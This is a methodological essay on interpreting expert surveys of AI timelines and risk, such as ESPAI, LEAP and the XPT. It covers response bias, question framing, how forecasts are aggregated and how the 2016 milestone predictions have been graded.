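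Another 492 people, about 15% of those who opened the survey, answered nothing. They could look at three pages before they had to give an answer, and only the third mentioned extinction. More than 15,000 others didn't open the survey, and the completion rate gives no information about them.

Data cleaning can also remove opinions, since a discarded answer has the same effect as a missing one. Grace and colleagues dropped about 1,350 of 17,793 answers about milestones, mostly because they were incomplete or gave lower probabilities for later years. They kept answers such as "never", which they entered as 100 million years, so respondents who expect no HLMI still count towards the combined date.

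The most persuasive check concerns respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, because they are unlikely to have taken part in order to sound an alarm. Their median probability of human extinction, or of similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 5%, the same as for the whole panel. Committed worriers therefore did not produce the 5% median by themselves.

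The check on risk leaves three things open. First, people who have thought little about the subject but answer anyway may differ from people who don't answer surveys. Second, 5% is a popular round number, so the median can stay there even if many people join or leave the sample. Which small probabilities people choose also depends partly on the question format. Third, people's views on risk don't determine the dates they expect. Someone can think HLMI harmless and still expect it in 2035. Grace and colleagues break down the HLMI dates by region, time in the field and citations, but not by how much thought people had given the subject.

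Two tables in the paper's appendix can't both be right if they describe the same people and the same question. The first shows that 71% of those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The next table gives a median of 5% for those who had thought more, but a group in which 71% answer above 10% has a median above 10%. This conflict doesn't affect the 5% median for people who had thought little. If the first table is correct, though, interest in the subject and worry about it go together, which is the condition for bias.

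### How much could opinionated people shift the date?

Some people refuse because of their opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, received an invitation in 2023, read the questions and declined. He objected that many of them took the viewpoint of people who fear an AI catastrophe.

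In 2024 the organisers gave people who didn't want to take part a link where they could explain why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did. Two said they hoped to prevent consequences such as support for slowing AI down, or attention going to long-term risks at the expense of present problems. AI Impacts suggests that such motives might account for about 10% of non-respondents, but thinks even that share is unlikely.

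Suppose this is true and all of these refusers would have given a date after 2047. They would make up 8.5% of everyone invited. If the other 91.5% resemble the respondents and split evenly around 2047, about 46% of everyone invited would give an earlier date, instead of 50%.

We can treat enthusiasts the same way. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI would arrive. Suppose they all gave early dates and none of them should be in the sample. Without them, 42.4 of the remaining 92.4 respondents are on the early side, again about 46%. Under both assumptions together, the early share falls to 42%, close to the 40% in the example above, where people who expected late dates answered at two-thirds the rate of those who expected early ones.

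These assumptions are harsh, because some people who have thought hard about HLMI surely expect it late, and those who object to a survey's viewpoint don't all agree about dates. So it is hard to get far below 40% by adjusting only for people with strong feelings. A much larger error would need a subtler cause, such as mild reluctance to answer among thousands of ordinary researchers who think the question is a waste of time. None of ESPAI's checks would detect that.

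### Region, gender and employer

The organisers of the 2023 round also looked up public information about 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't. When a group is under-represented, the error it causes in an average is roughly

(group's share of everyone invited − its share of respondents) × (difference between its opinion and everyone else's)

Non-response causes a large error only if a group's share of the respondents is far off and its forecasts differ greatly from everyone else's. Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and they expected less extreme outcomes from HLMI, both good and bad. But only about one in ten researchers in either group were women, so their share of the respondents was about three percentage points too low. Even if women's dates differed from men's by 20 years, and nothing suggests they did, correcting their share would move the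 combined date by only about seven months.

People who took their first degree in Asia answered at 84% of the overall rate, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else did. They made up 39% of the HLMI respondents whose region was reported. If they had answered at the overall rate, they would have made up about 46%. Seven percentage points times 11 years is a little over nine months, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the survey's HLMI forecast slightly earlier. The usual complaint is that the survey makes AI seem too close, and this correction would make it seem closer still.

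The regional gap was much wider in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives a combined forecast of 30 years to HLMI for people who had studied in Asia and 74 years for those who had studied in North America. For China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 and 76 years. Full automation of labour showed a similar pattern, with forecasts of 104 and 169 years. Many of the Asian-educated researchers were working elsewhere by the time of the survey.

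Forecasts from Asian-educated and North American-educated researchers were 44 years apart, but the imbalance in who answered was slight. Asian-educated researchers made up 30.5% of respondents and 34.3% of a random sample of non-respondents, a difference that could easily be chance. Replacing three in every hundred respondents, all North American-educated, with Asian-educated ones would have made the combined date a little over a year earlier. The make-up of the invitation list matters far more. With opinions like those of 2016, inviting only Asian-educated researchers would have produced a date of 2046, and inviting only North American-educated ones a date of 2090. Even a 100% response rate could not correct for who was invited or who enters the field.

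Nobody has a good explanation for the regional gap. Citation counts and seniority didn't predict the dates researchers gave in 2016, so age alone doesn't explain it. When two groups of well-qualified researchers differ by decades and neither has obviously better information, the combined date is a compromise that depends on how many from each group published at the chosen conferences.

The largest imbalance in 2023 was in where people worked. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Grace and colleagues report that most of the traits they looked up had no statistically significant association with people's answers about HLMI, but they don't publish dates by employer. If a quarter of the non-respondents worked in industry, and industry researchers expected HLMI ten years earlier than the rest, their underrepresentation would have made the combined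 date less than a year too late. But few authors at a conference work on the most advanced systems, so a figure for industry as a whole could hide a larger gap at the frontier laboratories.

Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part, answering at 69% of the overall rate. This should matter little, since forecast dates didn't vary significantly with citations, but the test for that used groups of only 53 to 63 people and could have missed a difference of several years.

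Comparisons like these can detect only bias that is correlated with a measured trait. Two women of the same age, with the same employer and number of citations, may still differ in whether they find the future of AI worth 16 minutes of their time, and that difference may determine both whether they answer and what they say.

### A larger survey with a lower response rate

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues has a larger sample than ESPAI 2023 but is weaker evidence about what the field thinks. The team, at University College London, took names from papers on a preprint site and emailed 99,516 authors in the summer of 2024. It sent two reminders and offered no payment. 7,595 people started the questionnaire and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses, keeping only completed questionnaires from people who had ticked a consent box.

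The paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts reports 4%, counting only those whose answers the team used. Response rates from different surveys are comparable only if they count respondents the same way.

| What to count | ESPAI 2023 | O'Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Opened or started the survey | 17.7% | 7.6% |
| Finished it | 14.4% | 5.3% |

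ESPAI does much better on either count, though its percentages exclude addresses that didn't work, which raises them slightly. The more important difference is that the London team doesn't report how its respondents compare with the people who didn't answer. It found that 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, but without the same figure for everyone invited, we can't tell whether industry researchers were less likely to answer or whether few were invited. O'Donovan and colleagues say they assume some self-selection took place.

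The two surveys' different answers about existential risk don't show that either sample is skewed. Only about 3% of the London respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI, while ESPAI's median respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similar. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud or disinformation, which are already happening.

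The London survey had no question about dates. Its closest question was whether AGI, which it left undefined, is inevitable, and 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Running the second calculation backwards shows how uneven the response would have to be to overturn this result. If believers and disbelievers were equally common among everyone invited, believers must have answered about 2.1 times as often as disbelievers (51 divided by 24). That is a big difference, though possible in an unpaid survey about AI. So the finding that believers outnumber disbelievers is fairly secure. Whether they are a majority is much less certain, because if they were only 5% more likely to answer than everyone else, their true share would be just under half.

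The same arithmetic applies to a survey reported in November 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. If the figure was 55%, for example, and supporters of a slowdown were 22% more likely to answer than everyone else, only about half of the researchers invited would favour one. People who want a slowdown have an obvious reason to respond, so a difference of that size would not be surprising. To put any weight on "more than half", a reader needs to know how many researchers were invited, how many answered and what the invitation told them. Even then, the result would show what researchers want rather than when they expect HLMI, since someone may favour a slowdown because she expects HLMI in three years or because she dislikes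 what AI is already doing.

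## Check the wording of the question and the calculation behind the headline date

In October 2023 one panel gave dates 69 years apart for what looks like the same event. Respondents who were asked about tasks put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, while those who were asked about occupations put a 50% chance on full automation of labour (FAOL) by 2116. Non-response can't explain the gap, because the organisers drew both groups at random from people who had accepted the same invitation.

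### Tasks and occupations

An occupation consists largely of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, they can do everything a surgeon or any other worker does. HLMI therefore seems to imply FAOL. A consistent forecaster would give FAOL the same date as HLMI or an earlier one, or perhaps a slightly later one if she thinks combining tasks into a job is itself difficult. The wording also favours an earlier date for FAOL, because it requires only that suitable machines could be built.

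The gap has appeared in every round with published figures for both questions. In 2016 the forecasts were 45 years away for HLMI and 122 for FAOL, and in 2022 they were 2060 and 2164. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers separately from the fitted curves, and the gap appears in the raw answers too. Half of the 2023 respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance that the milestone would arrive within a set number of years.

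| Median answer, 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

People may have read "feasible" differently in the two questions. Respondents were told to ignore adoption in both, but this is harder to do for a job, which brings to mind licences, customers and accountability for mistakes. If thinking about adoption added decades to the forecasts, though, it should have done so for every occupation. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, respondents from Asia, Europe and North America put the automation of truck drivers 10 to 13 years away and of retail salespeople 10 to 20 years away, although both jobs have obvious obstacles to adoption. They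 put the automation of AI researchers 80 to 124 years away.

That last range suggests that people see difficulties in their own job that they miss in other people's. The survey also drew FAOL respondents' attention to such difficulties. Before giving a forecast, they considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. HLMI respondents did neither. Attention to one's own job can't fully explain the later FAOL dates, since most FAOL respondents named an occupation outside computing. But thinking about any job that seems hard to automate could have much the same effect. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon or a senior manager may well give a later date for full automation than someone giving an overall impression of machine intelligence.

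This seems the most likely explanation, but ESPAI hasn't tested it. The survey has kept its questions almost identical from round to round, which helps measure trends but doesn't show how wording affects the answers. The organisers could test it by giving half of the FAOL group the final question without the ones that lead up to it.

Some respondents were certainly careless or confused. Grace and colleagues report that 206 of the 2,752 people who answered questions about milestones gave at least one set of probabilities that fell as time went on, which is impossible. Of these, 67 also gave probabilities that added up to 100, as if the three years were competing options. In the 2016 survey, respondents educated in Asia put the automation of AI researchers 109 years away and the automation of all occupations 104 years away, although the second includes the first. This may be a subtler sign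 of confusion, but a reversal this small could also come from people skipping one of the questions, or from the curve fitting. Random carelessness would scatter answers in both directions, so it would not make FAOL later in all three surveys. Haste is a more likely explanation, because people in a hurry answer from first impressions, and the two wordings may create different ones.

The questions also differ in an assumption. Only the HLMI respondents had to suppose that scientific activity continues without major disruption. Using roughly the published method, Adamczewski finds that FAOL reaches a 20% chance in 2051, by which time HLMI is already above 50%. Suppose that the assumption is the only difference between the questions, and let d be the chance of a major disruption before 2051. Then

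chance of FAOL by 2051 ≥ (1 − d) × 50%

For the left side to be as low as 20%, d must be at least 60%. Respondents would have to think it more likely than not that a war, a ban or some other disaster would seriously disrupt science within 28 years. The assumption probably explains only a small part of the gap.

The assumption that no disruption stops the work matters more to anyone who wants to use the 2047 date. If she sees a 20% chance of such a disruption before then, the panel's 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 becomes about 40%, plus whatever chance she gives to HLMI arriving before the disruption.

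Grace and colleagues also estimated the date a third way. They asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, and extended that rate in a straight line. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. It should be an overestimate, because most respondents said that progress had sped up. The projection gives the earlier date some support, though nobody knows how many areas of AI have to reach human level before machines can do everything.

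None of this shows which date the panel believes, and the panel may have no settled belief about an event this remote. Grace and colleagues count the framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. These effects distort comparisons much less when the wording stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier, so respondents to both questions had come to expect faster progress, even if the dates themselves are inaccurate.

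### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

A fixed-probabilities question gives respondents a probability and asks for the year, as in "How many years until there is a 50% chance?" A fixed-years question does the reverse, as in "How likely is it within 20 years?" Both ask for points on the same curve of probability over time, so a person with a clear view should give compatible answers. ESPAI randomly assigns each respondent one format for the whole survey.

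The fixed-years format produces later dates. In 2023 the HLMI forecast was 34 years in that format and 17 years in the other, or roughly 2057 and 2040. The published date of 2047 combines the two. The 17-year difference between formats is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds that attracted much attention. The difference in format does not explain that shift, since both rounds used both formats, and even the 34-year forecast from 2023 was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

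The same thing happens with narrower questions. Adamczewski looks at forecasts of when machines will be able to do a retail salesperson's job. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 85% of respondents put the 50% point at 2043 or earlier, so a typical answer in the first format would be unusually sceptical in the second.

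One possible reason is that fixed-probabilities questions make people name a year by which the milestone is 90% likely. Someone who doubts that it will ever happen has to write "never" or invent a distant date, whereas in the fixed-years format she can write "10%" next to "within 40 years". The years listed in fixed-years questions may also influence people by suggesting what range the organisers consider sensible. In ESPAI, the last HLMI question concerns 40 years and the last FAOL question 50, because the organisers made a mistake in an early round and kept it so that the results would stay comparable.

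Nobody knows which format is more accurate. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* notes that earlier research on forecasting found similar differences without settling the matter, and it therefore averages the two. Averaging is reasonable when there is no basis for choosing, but if one format is right and the other is badly wrong, the average will be wrong too.

The size of the effect varies between surveys, so readers can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have experiences of its own, such as feeling pain. The survey also used both formats and found no significant difference between them (p = 0.88). The researchers' raw answers still leaned toward earlier dates in the fixed-probabilities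 format: their median year for a 90% chance was 2100, but when the survey supplied 2100 as the date, their median chance was 70%. Dreksler and colleagues warn that the fixed-probabilities format may have made forecasts too early because respondents couldn't choose "never".

### Very small probabilities

The most extreme framing effect was on estimates of extinction risk. In a public survey that accompanied the XPT, some college graduates answered in percentages. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The median estimate of the extinction risk from AI was 5% in the first group and about 1 in 15 million in the second, nearly six orders of magnitude lower.

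The experiment changed the format and the examples at the same time. Format alone affects how large a risk feels. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive a 5% chance as less risky than a chance of 1 in 20. Someone trying to express "very unlikely" might therefore choose a smaller probability when she has to write "1 in X". But this effect is far too small to explain a factor of 750,000. Much of the difference probably came from the examples, which showed people how small a probability can be.

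In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace replies to the suggestion that the respondents behind ESPAI's 5% median for extinction or similar outcomes really believe the chance is much smaller. She argues that a researcher who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they meant what they wrote while those who answered 5% meant a chance near zero. She adds that she knows of only one study that found lower answers, and that those may be no more reliable than the higher ones.

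Her argument about whole numbers shows that people are unlikely to have rounded a tiny probability up to 5%, but not that they had a probability in mind before they read the question. The format may help to create one. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the tournament's organisers explain that people treat very small probabilities as zero in most situations, but exaggerate them when asked to think about them.

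Experts may be less susceptible than the public to the format of the question. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the Institute suggests that most experts in the tournament already had views on the subject, and that superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. Another commenter notes that even a much weaker effect, of three or four orders of magnitude, would drastically change the estimates. Testing researchers with both formats would show how susceptible they are.

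The problem affects dates for HLMI much less, because they depend mostly on probabilities between 10% and 90%. It could still affect the earliest part of a forecast. The median answer for the chance of FAOL within ten years was 0%, but some respondents who answered 0% may have meant 1% and others one in a million.

### A share of the panel is not a probability

LEAP's launch post reported a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, but panelists had answered a different question. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that they had predicted what percentage of LEAP's own panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match for events. In November 2025 the organisers corrected their report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

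The two can be far apart. A candidate whom forecasters expect to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. For LEAP, let p be the probability that a panelist gives to rapid progress, a the share of the panel that she thinks would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b the share that would choose it if it didn't. The share she should predict is

s = p × a + (1 − p) × b

If a forecaster trusts the panel completely, her answer equals the probability she gives to rapid progress. If she expects 80% of the panel to recognise rapid progress when it has happened and 15% to see it when it hasn't, an answer of 23% means she gives it only a 12% chance. If she expects 70% to recognise it and nobody to see it wrongly, the same answer means she gives it a 33% chance. LEAP didn't ask forecasters for these expectations, so nobody can calculate from the published average how likely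 they thought rapid progress was.

It's also unclear which question people thought they were answering. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, and at least one panelist later said that he had given a probability. The 28% figure for slow progress also needs care, because even the slow scenario has household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. A panelist who expects less must still treat "slow" as the closest match, so a vote for it does not mean that its details came true.

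The organisers had a sensible reason for this design. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but a panel vote will produce a number to score the forecasts against. The simplest improvement would be to ask panelists for both a direct probability, which shows what they believe, and a prediction of the vote, which can test their accuracy.

LEAP's AGI date also depends on the panel later agreeing that AGI has arrived. The forecasts don't separate how long panelists expect the technology to take from how long they expect their colleagues to take to agree.

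### From three answers to one date

ESPAI's analysts need several steps to turn answers into a headline, and each involves a choice. They first fit a smooth curve, F, to each person's three answers, so that F(t) is the probability of the milestone by year t. They chose the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, and set those numbers to minimise

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

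where the p's are the respondent's probabilities and the t's are the matching years.

A curve with only two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through all three points, so it can misrepresent what a person answered. One respondent in Adamczewski's examples gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gives 99.98%. The formula treats this as an error of ten percentage points, no worse than the difference between 50% and 60%, even though the curve replaces real doubt with near certainty. He informally estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. Even so, the overall forecast barely moved when he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points.

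The method of combining people matters much more. Suppose that three researchers give the following numbers of years, counting from 2026.

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Ben | 15 | 35 | 60 |
| Clara | 10 | 90 | 200 |

The mean of their 50% dates is (10 + 35 + 90) / 3 = 45 years, or 2071. The median is Ben's 35 years, or 2061. ESPAI's published dates come from the averaged curve instead. If we join each person's answers with straight lines rather than gamma curves, to keep the arithmetic simple, Asha's probability after 30 years is 90%, Ben's is 40% and Clara's is 20%. These average 50%, so the headline date is 2056.

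The same nine answers therefore support three headline dates, fifteen years apart. The averaged curve gives the earliest date here because Asha's near certainty by 2056 outweighs the other two's doubts.

The methods also respond differently to extreme answers. If Clara changes her 50% date from 90 years to 900, the mean rises to 315 years, the median stays at 35 and the date from the averaged curve moves by less than five years. This is why nobody uses the mean date for ESPAI. "Never" counts as 100 million years, so fewer than one "never" in every hundred answers is enough to produce the mean of about 784,000 years for a 50% chance of FAOL, when the median was 70.

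Choosing between the median and the averaged curve is harder. The averaged curve is the right forecast for someone who would trust one respondent picked at random. It also preserves disagreement, since a few people with very late dates will keep the average below 100% for centuries. The median tracks the middle of the panel, however far away the other forecasts are. Adamczewski finds that, for both HLMI and FAOL, the median starts below the average and later overtakes it, so it makes the panel look more certain about the timing.

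For FAOL, neither method produces a forecast that many respondents hold, because the fitted curves for 2080 and 2100 put one large group near 0% and another near 100%.

Some statisticians prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, because this gives extreme forecasts more weight. If two people answer 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%. If the 1% becomes 0.1%, the ordinary average barely changes, to 5.05%, while the geometric mean gives 1.0%. But a single answer of exactly 0% can make the result zero, and many ESPAI respondents answered 0% or 100%. Adamczewski could use the method only by replacing the extreme answers with milder ones, and the result depended heavily on the replacement values he chose.

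### Combining the two questions

Adamczewski's own analysis treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and gives them equal weight. It also uses medians and flexible curves. The table compares his result with the dates he gets from something close to the published method. (His FAOL date differs from the published 2116 by six years.)

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
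|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, averaged gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, averaged gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Two choices account for nearly all of the result. Including the FAOL answers made the middle date much later than the familiar 2047, and taking medians then narrowed the range. The 80% date in the combined analysis, 2103, is earlier than the 80% date for either question alone under the published method. If he had averaged the probabilities instead, the combined date would have had to lie between the two separate dates.

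He has high confidence in the flexible curves, which make almost no difference, and moderate confidence in combining the two questions. He has very low confidence that medians improve on averages, even though using them changes the numbers a lot. So 2073 shouldn't replace 2047 as the correct reading of the survey. The 2073 date also depends on weighting the two questions equally, which is hard to defend as more than a neutral starting point. A reader who thinks the list of occupations distorted the FAOL answers should give them less weight, which makes the date earlier, and a reader who thinks HLMI respondents overlooked the hardest jobs should give those answers less weight, which makes it later.

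One argument for combining the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is that articles seem to report only the HLMI date when the two are separate. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 results. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both. The sample is small, but it suggests that readers mostly see the earlier date, without learning that the same survey contains one about seventy years later.

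He recommends reporting two points on the curve instead of a single year, and showing how much individuals differ. In his combined analysis, the panel gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048, but the middle half of respondents range from 1% to 60%. By 2103 the chance is 80%, and the middle half range from 25% to 100%. These ranges are far wider than the published confidence intervals, which cover only sampling error.

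His report says that AI Impacts plans to use his code for later rounds, so the dates from 2024 may not be directly comparable with those published for 2023.

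## Compare earlier panels' predictions with what happened

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when HLMI will arrive, so the evidence has to come from older predictions whose dates have passed and from the narrower milestones that ESPAI has included since 2016.

### Promises from the early decades

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be mostly solved within a generation. All three expected success far too soon. The chess prediction, for instance, came true in 1997.

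These were confident individuals, and people still quote them partly because they were wrong. Donald Michie's poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s is a fairer test of the field. Almost none of them expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within ten years, and the rest split about evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. The 20-year group was wrong, and so was the 50-year group if it meant anything as demanding as HLMI. The last group may still be right, so the panel as a whole did better than its most famous colleagues. *Forecasting AI Progress* counts 19 surveys of this kind since 1972. Most of their combined dates fall between 2035 and 2050, so nobody can check them yet.

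In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions from an earlier version of the MIRI dataset. More than a third put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years after the prediction was made. They also reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like the predictions that had already failed. In 2016, AI Impacts traced the finding about experts to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed, but people still repeat it. Even a correct comparison would have shown only that the two groups named similar dates, because most of the dates were still in the future.

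### The milestones of 2016

ESPAI's first round covered 32 milestones, each put to a random subset of at least 24 respondents. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Scott Alexander graded them in June 2023 with the help of judges. The table lists twenty of them with two versions of the panel's median date, one from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* and one from Alexander's essay. The last column compares the outcome with the first version. The outcomes for the two mathematical milestones at the bottom come from later evidence.

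| Milestone | Median date, paper | Median date, Alexander | When AI reached it | Compared with the paper's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2019 | 2020 | Not by June 2023 | Later |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | 2019 | Slightly earlier |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2022 | 2021–22 | Not by June 2023 | Later |
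| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 2022 | 2020 | Not by June 2023 | Later |
| Sort lists much longer than any seen in training | 2022 | 2021 | 2022 | On time |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2023 | 2021 | Not by June 2023 | Later |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2023 | 2021 | 2022 | Earlier |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy room | 2024 | 2026 | 2022 | Earlier |
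| Translate like a fluent amateur | 2024 | 2023 | Not by June 2023 | Not due when graded |
| Provide telephone banking | 2024 | 2022 | Not by June 2023 | Not due when graded |
| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | 2026 | 2021 | Earlier |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2026 | 2020, or not by June 2023 | Disputed |
| Write a good school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 2023 | Earlier |
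| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 | Earlier |
| Answer questions that have no settled answer | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 | Earlier |
| Explain its own moves in a game | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 | Earlier |
| Turn a short video into one from a new angle | 2028 | 2026 | 2021 | Earlier |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played | 2034 | 2024–25 | Not by June 2023 | Not due when graded |
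| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2051 | By 2026 | Much earlier |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2066 | By 2026, on a lenient reading | Much earlier |

The two versions differ most on Alexander's best example, the school essay. He says the panel expected it in 2023, "exactly right", but the paper gives 2026, which makes the forecast three years too late. Alexander's dates all fall a whole or half number of years after 2016, so they are probably the median answers of respondents who were asked to name a year. That format usually produces earlier dates, and the paper combines it with the other format. Neither version is wrong, so people can choose whichever date helps them praise or criticise the panel.

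### What counts as achieved

ESPAI asks when a task will become feasible. Nobody can observe feasibility directly, so judges look for a demonstration. A demonstration before the forecast date shows that the forecast was too late. If there has been none by that date, the forecast may have been too early, or laboratories may not have seriously tried the task. Angry Birds is the subject of a small academic competition, and plausibly no large company ever made a serious attempt at it. Lack of effort is a less convincing explanation for laundry, because a robot that folded clothes as fast as shop staff would be worth a lot of money.

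The researchers who ran the 2019 survey therefore asked when each milestone would be achieved and made public. Forecasts of that are easier to check, but the question is different, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the researchers reworded many others too.

Reasonable graders disagree about when AI reached the Atari milestone. *Forecasting AI Progress* counts it as reached in March 2020, when DeepMind published a system called Agent57, but Alexander's judges did not count it as reached even in 2023. The size of the error also depends on how analysts combine the survey answers. For the same survey, the 2016 paper's method gives a median of 2025, and the method in *Forecasting AI Progress* gives late 2033. If the milestone was reached in March 2020, the panel's forecast was about five years too late by the first method and about thirteen by the second.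 If Alexander's judges are right, neither forecast was wrong yet in 2023.

The details of a milestone's wording can reverse the verdict on a forecast. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster rank at StarCraft 2 in 2019, above nearly all human players. If that counts as meeting the milestone, the panel's forecast was three years too late. But the milestone requires beating the best players at least half the time, given only a video of the screen, and on that reading the forecast was too early. For Go, the condition about practice games is essential. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol two months before the survey opened, after perhaps a hundred million games against itself, whereas Lee had played about 50,000. If the milestone is shortened to "beat humans at Go", it had already been met when the panel made its forecast.

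Even a single grader may be inconsistent. Alexander counts speech transcription and the new-angle video as reached when he scores the 2016 panel but as unreached when he scores the 2022 panel.

### Alexander's case for the panel, and his doubts

By Alexander's count, AI reached six milestones sooner than the 2016 panel expected and six later, so the panel's forecasts were not consistently too early or too late. He seems to count three milestones that came up to a year late as correct. The outcome fell outside the panel's 90% range only once, for Angry Birds. He called the accuracy "mind-boggling", and few people outside the field in 2016 would have predicted that AI would soon write passable history essays.

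But the even split comes from two opposite errors that cancel out in the total. On his dates, eleven milestones had a median of 2023 or earlier, and only poker and the school essay arrived by the year forecast. Another fifteen had a median of 2026, and six of those arrived four or five years early. So the panel was too optimistic about the milestones it thought were close and too cautious about some it thought were ten years away. A company that had used the list to decide which products to develop first would have done badly.

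Grading a list of forecasts before all its dates have passed can also bias the result. In June 2023, a milestone forecast for 2026 could already have been reached early, but it could not yet be late. A grader who counts the milestones reached so far will therefore tend to find that the panel's dates were too late, however accurate the panel really was. One remedy is to compare the number of milestones the panel expected by a fixed date with the number reached. *Forecasting AI Progress* does this for the milestones it follows. The 2016 respondents expected 3.92 of them by January 2022, with a 95% range of 1 to 7, and two had been reached. That is a respectable result, although almost any count would have fallen within so wide a range.

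Alexander lost much of his admiration for the panel when he looked at the 2022 round, which repeated the questions. By June 2023 AI had reached nine of the 32 milestones, all before their new median dates. Any milestone reached by then had to be early, because the earliest median date was 2024. But the panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening as early as they did. A well-calibrated panel should expect at most about three such surprises among 32 milestones.

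Some of the nine milestones had happened before the survey. The AI Pluribus beat leading poker players in 2019, but in 2022 the panel expected that milestone in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something already done, and so read the question as asking for something harder. That explanation doesn't apply to the five milestones that Alexander's judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed. The panel's median forecasts had put those four to ten years away.

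He also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 panel expected AI to achieve the tasks, with Angry Birds first, and the actual order.

His explanation is that people who have no detailed view of a task name a distance that sounds right, such as "about six years", whatever the current year is. A simple ratio measures this:

slip = change in the forecast date ÷ years between the surveys

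A slip of 0 means that the panel kept to its date, and a slip of 1 means that the date moved a year later for every year that passed. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical milestone moved three years later, a slip of 0.5. Grace and colleagues also found that 15 of the 18 milestones they compared with 2016 had moved later. If half of each forecast only reflects a habit of placing milestones a certain number of years away, the 2016 panel's success was partly luck. People who always say "seven years" would be right about the essay when asked in 2016 but wrong when asked in 2022.

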